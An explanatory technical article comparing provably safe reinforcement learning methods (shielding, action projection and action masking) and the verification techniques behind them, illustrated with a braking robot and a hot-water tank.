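# Provably safe reinforcement learning: shielding, action projection and safe action sets compared

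## The guarantee and the three ways of enforcing it

Provably safe reinforcement learning methods place a formal check between a learning agent and the system it controls, such as a car, a drone or a robot arm. The check uses a model of the system to establish whether an action could lead to a violation of a stated safety requirement. Only verified actions reach the system, both during and after training. In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues screened 620 papers, found 47 that met this description, and sorted them by how the method changes the agent's action. Action replacement exchanges an unsafe action for a safe one chosen without regard to the agent's proposal. Action projection moves the unsafe action to the closest safe one. Action masking works out the safe actions first and lets the agent choose only among those.

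### Why exploration conflicts with safety

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns a task by trial and error. At each step it observes the state s of its surroundings, chooses an action a, and receives a numerical reward and the next state. The standard model is the Markov decision process, a tuple (S, A, T, r, γ), where S is the set of states and A is the set of actions. T(s, a, s′) is the probability of moving from s to s′ under action a (a probability density if the states are continuous), r(s, a) is the reward, and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, determines how much later rewards count. The agent's policy, π(a|s), is its rule for choosing actions. The agent learns by adjusting this policy to increase the expected discounted sum of rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + ….

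The agent usually knows neither T nor r beforehand, so it has to learn what actions do by taking them. It mixes actions that have worked well with exploration, which means picking actions more or less at random. Krasowski (2024), in *Guaranteeing Complex Safety Specifications for Autonomous Vehicles via Reinforcement Learning*, writes that random exploration inherently contradicts a safety guarantee. A heavy penalty for collisions does not prevent the first collision, because the agent learns of the penalty by incurring it.

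According to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an overview in *Communications of the ACM*, even a trained agent that has stopped exploring and always takes the best action it knows may choose an unsafe one. Krasowski and colleagues explain that this can happen because the reward function may miss a detail that the agent then exploits, and because trained policies perform poorly in states unlike those in their training.

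Engineers could instead prove the finished policy safe before using it. Krasowski argues that this is rarely practical for vehicles because the proof would have to cover every possible traffic situation, and each policy update would require a new proof. Checking each action in the current state, just before the agent takes it, avoids both problems. It also makes training outside a simulator conceivable, which is useful because no simulator fully reproduces the physical world.

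### Soft, probabilistic and hard guarantees

"Safe" has several strengths in this literature. Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, define three levels with a constraint function c, which is zero or negative whenever the requirement holds:

- Soft constraints only encourage safety. The designer adds a penalty for violations to the objective, or limits the expected total of c over a run.
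- Probabilistic guarantees demand c ≤ 0 with at least some probability p below 1.
- Hard guarantees demand c ≤ 0 at every time step.

A limit on expected total cost can permit rare but catastrophic failures on individual runs. If one run in a thousand ends in a crash of cost 1 and the others incur no cost, the expected cost is 0.001, well within a budget of 0.01. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) raise this objection to constrained reinforcement learning in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*.

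It matters whether a probabilistic guarantee applies to each step or to a whole run. If each step is safe with probability 0.999 and the steps are independent, a run of 1,000 steps has about a 63 percent chance of containing at least one violation. Limits on whole runs are also difficult to enforce by checking one action at a time. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, describe the usual construction, which computes an action's risk as the probability of an eventual violation if the agent takes the action and then behaves as safely as possible. The check accepts the action if this risk is below a threshold. But the agent need not behave as safely as possible afterwards. In an example from *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a policy may take a certain risky action once in four steps without exceeding the permitted failure probability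 of 0.1. A check of this kind accepts the risky action at every step, because the risk is always computed as if the agent will behave as safely as possible from then on.

*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that no check can both enforce a limit on the probability of failure and allow every policy that respects it. In the paper's counterexample, the agent lands in one of two states with equal probability. Each state offers one action that leads to failure and one that does not, and the permitted failure probability is 0.5. A policy that takes the failing action in only one state fails with probability 0.5, which is within the limit, but a policy that takes it in both always fails. The check has access only to the state the agent has landed in, so it must either forbid a policy that respects the limit or allow the one that always fails.

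A hard guarantee leaves no permitted risk to distribute among states, so the conflict disappears. Whether an action is acceptable depends only on the current state, and a local check is enough for safety over the whole run. However, hard guarantees lead to more cautious behavior because they treat improbable events like likely ones, and they require disturbances with known bounds. Krasowski illustrates this caution with a vehicle whose route crosses that of a moving obstacle. Under soft constraints, the two collide slightly. With a hard guarantee, the vehicle slows down, lets the obstacle pass in front and reaches its goal later. Krasowski and colleagues use "provably safe reinforcement learning" to mean methods with hard guarantees in both training and deployment.

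### What counts as a safe action

An action that does no harm now can still make later harm unavoidable. According to *Human-AI Safety* (2024), this is the fundamental problem of safety-critical control. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a cliff. The car has to slow down long before it reaches the edge, when no sensor could yet detect anything abnormal.

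For example, a robot is 7 m from a wall and driving towards it at 6 m/s. Once per second, its policy chooses an acceleration between −4 and 4 m/s², which stays constant for that second unless the robot stops, in which case the brakes hold it. The policy proposes +1 m/s². In the next second the robot would cover 6.5 m and end half a metre from the wall. But it would then be moving at 7 m/s and need 7²/8 ≈ 6.1 m to stop under full braking, so it could no longer avoid a crash.

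An acceleration a is therefore safe if the robot can still stop afterwards. After one second it has covered 6 + a/2 metres and moves at 6 + a, and its stopping distance at full braking is (6 + a)²/8. The condition is

7 − 6 − a/2 ≥ (6 + a)²/8.

Multiplying by 8 and collecting terms gives a² + 16a + 28 ≤ 0, or (a + 2)(a + 14) ≤ 0, which holds for a between −14 and −2. The robot cannot brake harder than 4 m/s², so the safe actions are those in [−4, −2].

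Krasowski and colleagues put this idea into general form. Let S_s be the set of states in which the safety requirement holds at that moment; for the robot, these are all positions short of or at the wall. The safety function φ(s, a) returns 1 if it has verified action a in state s as safe, and 0 otherwise. It may reject an action that is in fact safe, but it never accepts an unsafe one. Two further sets follow from it:

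A_φ(s) = {a : φ(s, a) = 1}, the safe action set in state s;

S_φ = {s : A_φ(s) is not empty}, the verified states, all of which lie in S_s.

If A_s(s) is the set of all safe actions, then A_φ(s) ⊆ A_s(s) ⊆ A. For the robot, the first two sets are equal because the formula is exact. A more cautious check, based on only 3 m/s² of braking after the first second, would accept only [−4, −2.38] and reject −2.2, which is safe.

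The guarantee requires that φ returns 1 for an action a in state s only if every state s′ that can follow (i) lies in S_s and (ii) has at least one verified action, so that A_φ(s′) is not empty. This condition defines verification in one state by verification in the next, and it does not determine φ on its own. For example, a function that rejects every action satisfies it but leaves S_φ empty. A useful φ must also be based on a control invariant set, which is a set of states where some admissible action always keeps the system inside the set, or on a plan that ends in such a set. For the robot, this set consists of the states in which the distance to the wall is at least the stopping distance, since full braking preserves that relation.

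### The proposition and its proof

The central result is that if the system starts in a verified state and executes only verified actions, every state it visits satisfies the safety requirement and a verified action is always available.

The proof is by induction over time steps. The first state s₀ lies in S_φ by assumption. If sₜ lies in S_φ, then A_φ(sₜ) contains at least one action, and the system executes some aₜ from it. Because φ(sₜ, aₜ) = 1, every possible next state lies in S_s and has a non-empty safe action set, so sₜ₊₁ also lies in S_φ. Since S_φ is part of S_s, the requirement holds at every step. If an episode ends after a fixed number of steps, its last state only needs to lie in S_s, because no action follows. Krasowski and colleagues state the weaker proposition that a safe sequence of actions exists, but the same induction covers any sequence of verified actions.

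The robot shows how narrowly the second half of the claim can hold. If it executes −2, the mildest safe action, then one second later it is 2 m from the wall at 4 m/s, and its stopping distance is exactly 2 m. The safe action set is still not empty, but it now contains only −4, which brings the robot to rest at the wall.

The proof does not depend on the reward, the learning algorithm or the quality of the policy, so a neural network with random initial weights is as safe behind the check as a fully trained one. Oh and colleagues prove the corresponding result for their setting, showing that the system never leaves the safe set of states, whatever sequence of policies a learning algorithm produces during training.

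The guarantee depends entirely on its premises. The system has to start in a verified state, and the model behind φ has to contain everything the real system can do. Alshiekh and colleagues make the second condition explicit in their method. They derive the check from a game between the system and its environment, in which any environmental behaviour outside the model counts as a win for the system, so the proof provides no guarantee once the model is wrong. The requirement also has to capture what people care about. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a vision system, where a check can keep the agent out of every state that the model marks as a collision but cannot ensure that the camera software recognises an object correctly.

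In practice, hard guarantees differ from threshold methods in whether a safe action always exists. Under the proposition, the agent never reaches a state with an empty safe action set while the premises hold. With a threshold method, the agent can reach a state where no action meets the risk threshold, and Pranger and Könighofer's software then permits the least risky actions available.

### Three corrections, one guarantee

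The induction requires only that the executed action belong to A_φ(s), regardless of how it was chosen. Replacement, projection and masking therefore give the same guarantee when they use the same φ, and a claim that one of them is "safer" must be about the verification. The three methods do differ in what they need at each step.

Action replacement executes the proposed action a if φ(s, a) = 1. Otherwise it executes a substitute ψ(s), which depends only on the state. The substitute may be drawn at random from the safe action set or come from a failsafe controller, a verified backup such as full braking. With a failsafe controller, the method only needs to check whether the proposed action is safe and have one safe action available.

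Action projection solves an optimisation problem to find, among all actions â with φ(s, â) = 1, the one closest to a. This requires constraints that a solver can handle within one time step, as well as a meaningful distance between actions. Such a distance exists for accelerations but may not exist for choices such as "change lane" or "follow the lane".

Action masking needs the most information, because the safe action set, or a large part of it, must be known before the agent chooses. If verification can confirm only one or two actions as safe in the time available, the agent has too few options to learn from. Krasowski writes that masking is often feasible only with a finite set of actions. Replacement and projection often require less computation, according to *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025), because they need to find only one safe action.

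Under replacement or projection, the agent can keep proposing unsafe actions indefinitely and needs no information about the corrections. Both methods therefore also work with a policy that has finished training. Masking restricts which actions the agent can choose, so the learning algorithm must be able to take the set of permitted actions into account.

For the robot with its proposal of +1, the answers are:

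- Replacement by a failsafe controller executes −4, full braking; replacement by a random safe action executes some value between −4 and −2.
- Projection executes −2, the safe value closest to +1.
- Masking by rescaling executes −2.75.

The last figure comes from a formula by Krasowski and colleagues that compresses the whole action range into the safe one. The value +1 lies five eighths of the way from −4 to 4, so the formula maps it to the point five eighths of the way from −4 to −2, which is −4 + (5/8) · 2 = −2.75. They state the formula for ranges with a common centre. The robot's two intervals have different centres, but the result is still a safe action.

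### What the names mean

The field uses its terms inconsistently, especially "shield". Alshiekh and colleagues, who introduced the word to reinforcement learning, used it for two methods. Their "preemptive" shield gives the agent a list of safe actions (masking), and their "post-posed" shield overwrites an unsafe choice (replacement). Later authors, including Pranger and Könighofer, use the terms "pre-shield" and "post-shield". The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends "shield" to projection, so that a shield may be an action mask when actions are discrete and a projection operator when they are continuous. Here "shield" means action replacement unless stated otherwise.

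"Projection" is not stable either. When Heck and colleagues turn a pre-shield into a post-shield, they strike the unsafe actions out of the policy's probabilities, rescale the remainder so that it sums to one, and call this projection. It is the same calculation that Krasowski and colleagues give for masking with discrete actions:

π_m(a|s) = φ(s, a) π(a|s) / Σ π(a′|s), with the sum over all a′ in A_φ(s).

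No distance between actions enters into it.

Control engineers prefer the term "safety filter". Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, treat safety filtering as another name for projection. Oh and colleagues use the term more broadly, for any automatic process that monitors proposed actions and changes them where necessary. Their ideal filter must output a safe action and leave safe proposals unchanged, and both full braking and projection can meet that definition. Oh and colleagues reserve "shield" for checks built on a simplified model with finitely many states. That distinction concerns how to verify an action and doesn't specify how to correct it. Markgraf and colleagues also classify the methods differently, separating those that first describe the safe action set geometrically from those that work directly with the safety constraints.

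A "safe set" can be a set of states or a set of actions, and a "safe state" can mean two things. The robot half a metre from the wall at 7 m/s is in a safe state in the sense of S_s, because it has not hit anything. In *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the same state would be "dangerous", because only states from which the agent can avoid a violation forever are called "safe". Game theorists call the set of all such states the winning region, and control theorists call it the maximal control invariant set within the permitted states. No correct φ for an unlimited horizon can verify a state outside this set. The meaning of φ also differs between papers. Oh and colleagues use it for the filter itself, which returns an action, while Pranger and Könighofer use it for the safety requirement.

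## How an action is verified as safe

In a continuous state space, infinitely many states can follow an action, so no program can check them one by one. Methods for computing the safety function φ therefore work with sets of states, or with functions that describe such sets. They may approximate these sets, as long as every error makes φ more cautious. A computed set of reachable states must include every state the system can reach but may include others, while a computed set of safe states may leave out some safe states but must not include any unsafe ones.

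Krasowski and colleagues describe two bases for φ, invariant sets and plans. Most of the work for an invariant set is done before training, while for a plan it is done in the fraction of a second before each action.

### Control invariant sets and the containment test

The robot is again 7 m from a wall and moving at 6 m/s, and each second it chooses an acceleration between −4 and 4 m/s². An unknown slope now changes its acceleration by up to 1 m/s² in either direction, by an amount that is constant within each second. Full braking then guarantees a deceleration of only 3 m/s², so the robot needs up to v²/6 metres to stop from speed v. The states with distance d ≥ v²/6 form a robust control invariant set, because full braking keeps the robot in this set on every permitted slope.

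This set has a curved boundary, and containment is easier to test against flat faces. For speeds up to 9 m/s, three straight lines give a slightly smaller set:

d ≥ 0.5v, d ≥ 1.5v − 3, d ≥ 2.5v − 9.

Full braking also keeps the robot inside this set. For example, if the robot satisfies the middle condition at a speed v between 3 and 6 m/s, one second of braking on the worst slope reduces its speed to v − 3 and leaves it at least d − v + 1.5 metres from the wall. This distance is at least 0.5(v − 3), so the robot then satisfies the first condition.

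To verify an action, φ computes all states that can follow it and tests whether they lie in the invariant set. Krasowski and colleagues represent the possible next states as a zonotope, a centrally symmetric set with a centre c and a matrix G whose columns are called generators. It consists of all points c + Gλ in which every entry of λ lies between −1 and 1. If the invariant set has the form {s : Cs ≤ q}, the zonotope lies inside it exactly when

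Cc + |CG|1 ≤ q.

- Each row of C, with its entry in q, describes one face of the invariant set. The row gives the direction perpendicular to the face, and the entry in q gives the limit in that direction.
- Cc shows how far the centre of the zonotope lies in each of these directions.
- CG shows how far each generator moves a point in each direction. The absolute value is there because λ can have either sign, and the worst case is always the sign that pushes towards the face.
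- The symbol 1 stands for a vector of ones, which adds up the contributions of all generators.

The left side is therefore the farthest that any possible next state extends towards each face.

For the robot, an acceleration a gives the centre (1 − a/2, 6 + a), and the slope adds one generator, (−0.5, 1). The middle face has the row (−1, 1.5) and the limit 3. With a = −4, the centre is (3, 2), so Cc = 0 and |CG|1 = 2. Their sum is 2, which is within the limit, and the other faces also permit the action. With a = −3, the sum is 4, so φ rejects the action. The test accepts everything from −4 to −3.5. The curved set would allow accelerations up to about −3.38, so the straight faces rule out a few safe actions.

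This method needs a model with bounded disturbances and the limits on states and actions. It produces an explicit safe set, usually with a controller that keeps the system inside. The test takes little computation, but the number of faces can grow very quickly. A zonotope with p generators in n dimensions can have up to twice as many faces as there are ways to choose n − 1 generators from p. With 20 generators, the maximum is 40 faces in two dimensions, 31,008 in six and 335,920 in ten. Krasowski and colleagues can compute invariant sets for high-dimensional nonlinear systems in generator form, but they found that converting these sets to faces took too much computation.

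Linear systems allow much larger computations. In *Projection-free computation of robust controllable sets with constrained zonotopes*, Vinod, Weiss and Di Cairano (2024) compute the states from which a controller can steer a linear system through a 20-step sequence of constraints despite disturbances. For a system with 100 dimensions, this took under 15 seconds on a standard computer. Their result is an inner approximation, so it can only err by leaving out states that are safe.

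### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability finds the largest possible safe set by treating safety as a game between the controller and the disturbance. Let g(s) be the margin to failure in state s, negative once the system has failed; for the robot, g is the distance to the wall. The value V(s) is the smallest margin that will ever occur if the controller plays as well as possible and the disturbance as badly as possible. In discrete time, Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions*, write the game as

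V(s) = min { g(s), max_a min_w V(f(s, a, w)) },

where f(s, a, w) is the state that follows action a under disturbance w. The minimum over w stands inside the maximum over a, so the disturbance can respond to the chosen action. This is again the cautious assumption.

For the robot on the unknown slope, V = d − v²/6. Its current value is 7 − 6 = 1, so the robot can still stop at least 1 m from the wall. The safety function accepts an action if V is at least zero in every state that can follow. The states with V ≥ 0 form the maximal robust safe set. The solution also supplies a backup controller, which takes the maximising action in each state.

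Standard solvers compute V on a grid whose size grows exponentially with the number of state dimensions. At 100 points per dimension, a two-dimensional system needs 10,000 grid points, a four-dimensional one 100 million and a ten-dimensional one 10²⁰. Krasowski and colleagues put the practical limit at four dimensions. Once V is available, looking up its value during operation takes little computation.

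A grid also introduces error, because a value of V interpolated between grid points may be too high. *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (2025) computes a lower bound on V that accounts for the discretisation error, so a filter that uses this bound keeps its hard guarantee.

### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function h describes a safe set as the states with h(s) ≥ 0. Its defining condition is

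dh/dt ≥ −α(h),

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Deep inside the set, h may fall quickly. It must fall more slowly as the system approaches the boundary, and at h = 0 it may not fall at all. Every state in the set must offer an admissible action that meets this condition, and with disturbances the action must meet it in the worst case.

For many vehicles and robots, the action enters the equations of motion linearly, so the condition is a single linear inequality in the action, which a computer can check almost instantly.

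On level ground, h = d − v²/8 works for the robot. The rate of change of h is −v(1 + a/4), which is zero under full braking, so an admissible action always exists. In the current state, h = 2.5, and with α(h) = h the condition permits accelerations up to about −2.33.

A valid h has to include the stopping distance, so the designer must solve much of the safety problem before writing h down. Using the distance alone, h = d, does not work because its rate of change is −v no matter how hard the robot brakes. If the robot is moving too fast for its distance, no action can satisfy the condition.

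The condition also assumes that the controller can react at every instant. With α(h) = 2h, it permits an acceleration of −0.67 in the current state. If the robot held that value for a full second, it would end up 1.33 m from the wall and need 3.56 m to stop. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, give a version for discrete decisions:

h(next state) − h(current state) ≥ −α(h(current state)), with α(r) ≤ r.

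With α(r) = r, this gives the interval [−4, −2] for the robot on level ground, the same interval as the direct calculation from stopping distances. With α(r) = r/2, it gives [−4, −2.90], so the safeguard intervenes earlier.

There is no general method for finding h. Schoellig and colleagues describe constructing it as difficult for nonlinear systems, and the resulting safe set is usually smaller than the maximal one. According to Krasowski and colleagues, the computation needed to synthesize h automatically can grow exponentially with the dimension, and moving obstacles make synthesis harder.

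Motor limits are a common source of error. Oh and colleagues tested a published formula for h on a pendulum that has to stay within 60 degrees of upright. The formula came from a setting with no limit on the control input, and it was no longer a valid barrier function once they imposed one. Yet when they simulated 20 trajectories under worst-case disturbances with a filter built on the formula, none failed. Passing such tests is therefore weak evidence that h is valid.

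Oh and colleagues also prove that the value function V from the Hamilton-Jacobi game is itself a barrier function in discrete time. From any state with V ≥ 0, the backup controller's action keeps V from decreasing under any disturbance. This solves the problem of finding h in principle, but it brings back the computational burden of finding V.

### Plans that end in a safe terminal set

A predictive safety filter accepts a proposed action if it can find further actions for which every predicted state satisfies the safety requirement and the last one lies in a terminal set. The terminal set must be control invariant, but it can be small, such as standing still for a car or states close to a steady hover for a drone, so the filter does not need a large precomputed safe set.

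On level ground, the robot can use "at rest at or before the wall" as its terminal set. The proposal −2 passes with a two-second horizon, because braking at −4 for the next second stops the robot exactly at the wall. The proposal −1 fails because it leaves the robot 1.5 m from the wall at 5 m/s. The horizon must also be long enough for the robot to stop. At 9 m/s the robot cannot stop within two seconds, so a two-second filter would reject every action even if the wall were a kilometre away.

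After the robot executes the first action of an accepted plan, the remaining actions followed by the terminal controller form a new valid plan. Every accepted action therefore leads to a state with at least one acceptable action, as the proof of safety requires. If the solver finds no new plan in time, the system can continue with the previous one.

This argument no longer holds if a disturbance moves the system away from the prediction. Robust versions leave a margin by tightening the constraints on the intermediate states. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) points out that the states for which a robust plan exists form a robust control invariant set. The filter therefore uses a large invariant set without an explicit description of it.

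This method requires solving an optimisation problem at every step. According to Schoellig and colleagues, the problem is a quadratic program when the dynamics and constraints are linear, and standard solvers handle it quickly. Nonlinear dynamics make the problem nonconvex, so a solver may fail to find a plan even when one exists. Krasowski and colleagues report that robust versions for fast systems are often limited to linear models. They also know of no straightforward way to keep the guarantee when obstacles move and the terminal set changes over time.

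Model predictive shielding, a variant that takes less computation, simulates one fixed backup policy instead of searching for a plan. It accepts fewer actions because the backup policy may miss a safe plan that a search could find.

### Forward reachable sets

Set-based reachability analysis predicts sets of states instead of single trajectories. The forward reachable set at time t contains every state the system can be in at that time, given all permitted starting states, inputs and disturbances. An action is verified as safe if none of these sets overlaps an unsafe region. As Krasowski notes, a physical system also moves between time steps, so the analysis has to cover whole time intervals. Otherwise a fast vehicle could pass through a thin obstacle between two checks.

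Zonotopes suit this calculation because, if the dynamics are linear, the program multiplies the centre and generators by the same matrix at each step and appends generators for the new disturbances. Nonlinear dynamics require a linear approximation and an extra disturbance large enough to cover the approximation error.

The predicted sets grow with the horizon. If the robot's commanded acceleration is fixed and an unknown slope changes its actual acceleration by up to 1 m/s² in either direction, its position is uncertain by ±0.5 m after one second, ±2 m after two and ±4.5 m after three. A long prediction may therefore overlap an obstacle that a controller reacting to the slope would avoid.

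Krasowski and colleagues describe the method as applicable to general nonlinear systems whose uncertainties all have known bounds. For most set representations, the computation required grows polynomially with the number of state dimensions, whereas it grows exponentially for a Hamilton-Jacobi grid. This is partly because the analysis starts from the current state and ignores the rest of the state space. Unlike a grid, the method cannot represent sets of arbitrary shape. It also covers only the time up to its horizon, so a guarantee for all time still requires a terminal set or an invariant set.

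### Proofs in differential dynamic logic

Engineers can also prove a theorem about the system once and let φ evaluate the resulting formula. Such theorems can be written in differential dynamic logic, which describes a system as a program that combines control decisions with differential equations. In this logic, [α]P means that P holds in every state the program α can reach.

Let b be the robot's braking power and T the time between its decisions. The safety theorem for level ground then has the form

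d ≥ v²/(2b) → [(choose a permitted acceleration; move for at most T)*] d ≥ 0,

where the star stands for any number of repetitions. The permitted accelerations are full braking and any a that leaves the robot enough room to stop:

d − vT − aT²/2 ≥ (v + aT)²/(2b), with v + aT ≥ 0.

The proof shows that d ≥ v²/(2b) remains true in every repetition. It treats the braking power b and the decision interval T as symbols, so it covers every value of both. During operation, evaluating φ only requires inserting the current numbers into the inequality.

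The theorem prover KeYmaera X checks such proofs. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) reports that it automates much of the work, including the search for invariants, though harder systems still need an expert. The version of the logic in *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2020) builds its basic formulas from comparisons between polynomials. In the worst case, the computation needed to decide such formulas grows doubly exponentially with the number of variables. The published learning examples are therefore small, such as adaptive cruise control, in which a car adjusts its speed to the car ahead.

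These proofs hold only for the model in the theorem. *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2019) relaxes this restriction by using several candidate models. According to Krasowski and colleagues, the guarantee then holds if at least one candidate is correct at all times.

### How far verification scales

The main obstacle for Hamilton-Jacobi reachability is its grid, which grows exponentially with the number of state dimensions, so many researchers instead train a neural network to satisfy the equation for V. This handles more dimensions but gives up the guarantee. *ConDR* (2026) explains that such a network matches the true value function only in the limit where the error in the equation vanishes everywhere.

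The remaining errors can lead the network to rate an unsafe state as safe. *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows* (2026) examines networks that satisfy the equation everywhere except at kinks, where the slope of the function jumps. The errors at those points are optimistic. Error bounds can correct for this, but according to *ConDR* the existing ones enlarge the set by the size of the worst violation. A large error in one small region can then make the filter overcautious everywhere.

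Oh and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a controller and a disturbance against each other, then used the resulting value function as a barrier. Their largest test used a simulated four-legged robot with a 36-dimensional state. The disturbance could push the robot with a force of up to 50 newtons, and the robot failed if a corner of its torso came within 10 cm of the ground. The robot stayed safe in all 50 trials with the learned barrier, in 38 percent with a simpler filter that switched to a learned backup policy at the last moment, and in 16 percent without a filter.

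Both filters would be provably safe if the value function were exact, so the simpler filter's failures reflect errors in the learned approximation. The learned barrier also lacks a proof of safety. Fifty trials without a failure are compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a true failure rate of almost 6 percent. Oh and colleagues say that the theory of the exact solution does not apply directly to the neural version, and they propose further verification after training.

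In *Verifiable Safety Q-Filters via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Multiplicative Q-Networks*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2025) train a network to rate pairs of states and actions, then use an optimisation solver to search for any pair that the network wrongly accepts. They retrain the network on any such pair the solver finds. If the solver proves that none exists, the network provides a hard safety guarantee for the modelled system. This worked on four tasks, but the networks had only 2,560 parameters, their inputs had three to six dimensions, and the dynamics contained no disturbances.

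The proof also reduced the safe set. For a simulated robot arm, the set's size fell from 0.66 after retraining to 0.50 after verification. An ordinary network of comparable depth ended with a verified set of size zero on all four tasks. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) also combines training with verification but first learns the dynamics model from data, so its proof covers only the learned model.

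*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) uses a neural network without having to verify it. The method starts with a small region around an equilibrium and a linear controller that provably keeps the system there. A separate network learns to steer the system into this region. During operation, a program simulates the system under this network from the current state for a fixed time. The state counts as safe only if the simulated path meets the safety requirement throughout and ends in the region. A badly trained network therefore makes the safe set smaller but cannot put an unsafe state into it.

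To check an action, the program calculates how the action would change the simulated path. This yields linear inequalities in the action, roughly one for each simulated time point. The amount of computation in the main step grows with the cube of the number of state dimensions, not exponentially.

For a wheeled vehicle with three state dimensions, this safe set covered 98 percent of the maximal one, measured on a cross-section and with a longer simulation time than in the main experiments. The largest test used a simulated drone with ten state dimensions that had to fly a loop without rising above 3 m. The method needed 0.62 milliseconds per decision, and the drone stayed within the limit in all 10,000 test episodes. A hand-designed barrier function was equally safe, but its condition could adjust only the thrust, not the rotation. Its typical position error was 3.71 m, compared with 0.59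 m for the new method.

This is a hard guarantee, but it requires exactly known dynamics and no disturbances. It also assumes that the controller runs fast enough that checks at discrete time steps cover the motion between them. Yun and colleagues leave uncertain dynamics and tests on real hardware to future work. The ten-dimensional drone is therefore proven safe only in the absence of disturbances. The 36-dimensional walking robot is subject to disturbances, but there is no proof that it is safe.

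### Pairing verification with correction

None of these methods determines what happens to a rejected action. In their experiments, Krasowski and colleagues used the same invariant set for replacement, projection and masking. Their survey also lists two 2022 papers by Selim and colleagues that use reachability analysis, one to replace unsafe actions and the other to project them.

Some pairings are nevertheless much more common. The table counts the 21 methods that the survey lists as independent of a particular application.

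| Verification method | Replacement | Projection | Masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set-based reachability | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Control barrier functions | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Predictive plans | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Differential dynamic logic | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Hamilton-Jacobi reachability | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Automata from temporal logic | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Linear constraints on the action | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Robust control invariant set | 1 | 0 | 0 |

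The pattern follows from what each method produces. A barrier function yields an inequality in the action, which a solver needs to find the closest safe action. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability comes with a backup controller that can supply a replacement action. A formula from a theorem prover takes so little compute to evaluate that φ can test every action on a short list, which suits masking. These pairings are convenient but not required. Oh and colleagues, for example, use a Hamilton-Jacobi value function for projection, a combination that does not occur among the 21 methods.

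Krasowski's 2024 dissertation compares five verification methods: predictive filters, barrier functions, set-based reachability, Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, and model checking with temporal logic. It rates them on how well they suit each of the three corrections, moving obstacles, advanced safety specifications, and autonomous driving and ship navigation. Krasowski considers set-based reachability well suited to all three corrections, and especially to changing, uncertain surroundings. Barrier functions and predictive filters are common choices for projection. Model checking handles advanced specifications best, while predictive filters and set-based reachability look most promising for cars and ships.

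The dissertation calls the diagram "our qualitative assessment", so it reflects one author's judgement rather than a measurement. Krasowski's own methods rely mainly on set-based reachability, which ranks best in the diagram. In the survey's count, set-based reachability is also the most versatile method, but Krasowski is the survey's first author, and the only masking entry for this method is the survey's own experiment.

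## Action replacement and shields

Action replacement executes the substitute ψ(s) whenever φ rejects the proposed action. Krasowski and colleagues found two general versions of ψ in the literature: a failsafe controller and a uniform random draw from the safe action set A_φ(s).

### Failsafe controller or random safe action

A failsafe controller needs only one verified action, which can be ready before the agent proposes anything. Suppose a program verified the agent's action in the previous step, followed by full braking. The braking part of that plan is still valid, so the program can spend the current step checking the new proposal, again followed by full braking. If the check succeeds, the system executes the proposal and stores the new braking plan. If the check fails or runs out of time, the system follows the stored plan. The program never has to determine which other actions are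 safe. According to Krasowski and colleagues, a failsafe controller is the only feasible option in complex, time-critical situations, where computing the safe action set takes too long.

Sampling a random safe action requires either knowing the whole safe action set or guessing repeatedly. On level ground, the safe interval for the robot 7 m from the wall at 6 m/s is [−4, −2], a quarter of its action range. A program that draws from the full range finds a safe action after four tries on average. With six independent motors and a quarter of each motor's range safe, the average would be 4⁶ = 4,096 tries, each of which must be verified. A program with a time limit therefore needs a failsafe action in reserve.

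For the robot, the failsafe controller executes −4. One second later the robot is 3 m from the wall at 2 m/s, and the safety condition becomes

3 − 2 − a/2 ≥ (2 + a)²/8,

which permits every acceleration up to about +0.47. The policy can choose freely again within this range and may even speed up slightly. A random safe action is −3 on average. An acceleration of −3 leaves the robot 2.5 m from the wall at 3 m/s, where it has to keep braking at 1.54 m/s² or more.

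### Synthesising a shield by solving a game

Alshiekh and colleagues compute a shield before training from a written safety requirement. In one of their examples, an agent opens and closes the inflow valve of a 100-litre hot-water tank and tries to save heating energy. Between 0 and 1 litre flows out per second, and between 1 and 2 litres flow in per second while the valve is open. The tank must never run dry or overflow. To limit wear, the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds.

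The designer first writes these requirements in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events. The operator G means "always" and X means "at the next step". The formula G(level > 0) keeps the tank from running dry, and

G((open ∧ X close) → XX close ∧ XXX close)

requires a valve that has just closed to stay closed for two further steps. The method accepts only safety requirements, whose violation always shows after finitely many steps. "The tank is eventually full" is not one, because the tank could still fill up later.

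A program then translates the formula into an automaton, a machine with finitely many states that reads the action and the observed water level at each step. The automaton enters an error state as soon as the sequence violates the formula. Its other states record the history needed to check the formula, in this case how recently the valve moved.

The automaton does not describe how water behaves, so the designer supplies a second automaton as an abstraction of the environment. It specifies how the water level can change, without probabilities or energy use. It may be much coarser than the real tank, but it must allow everything the real tank can do.

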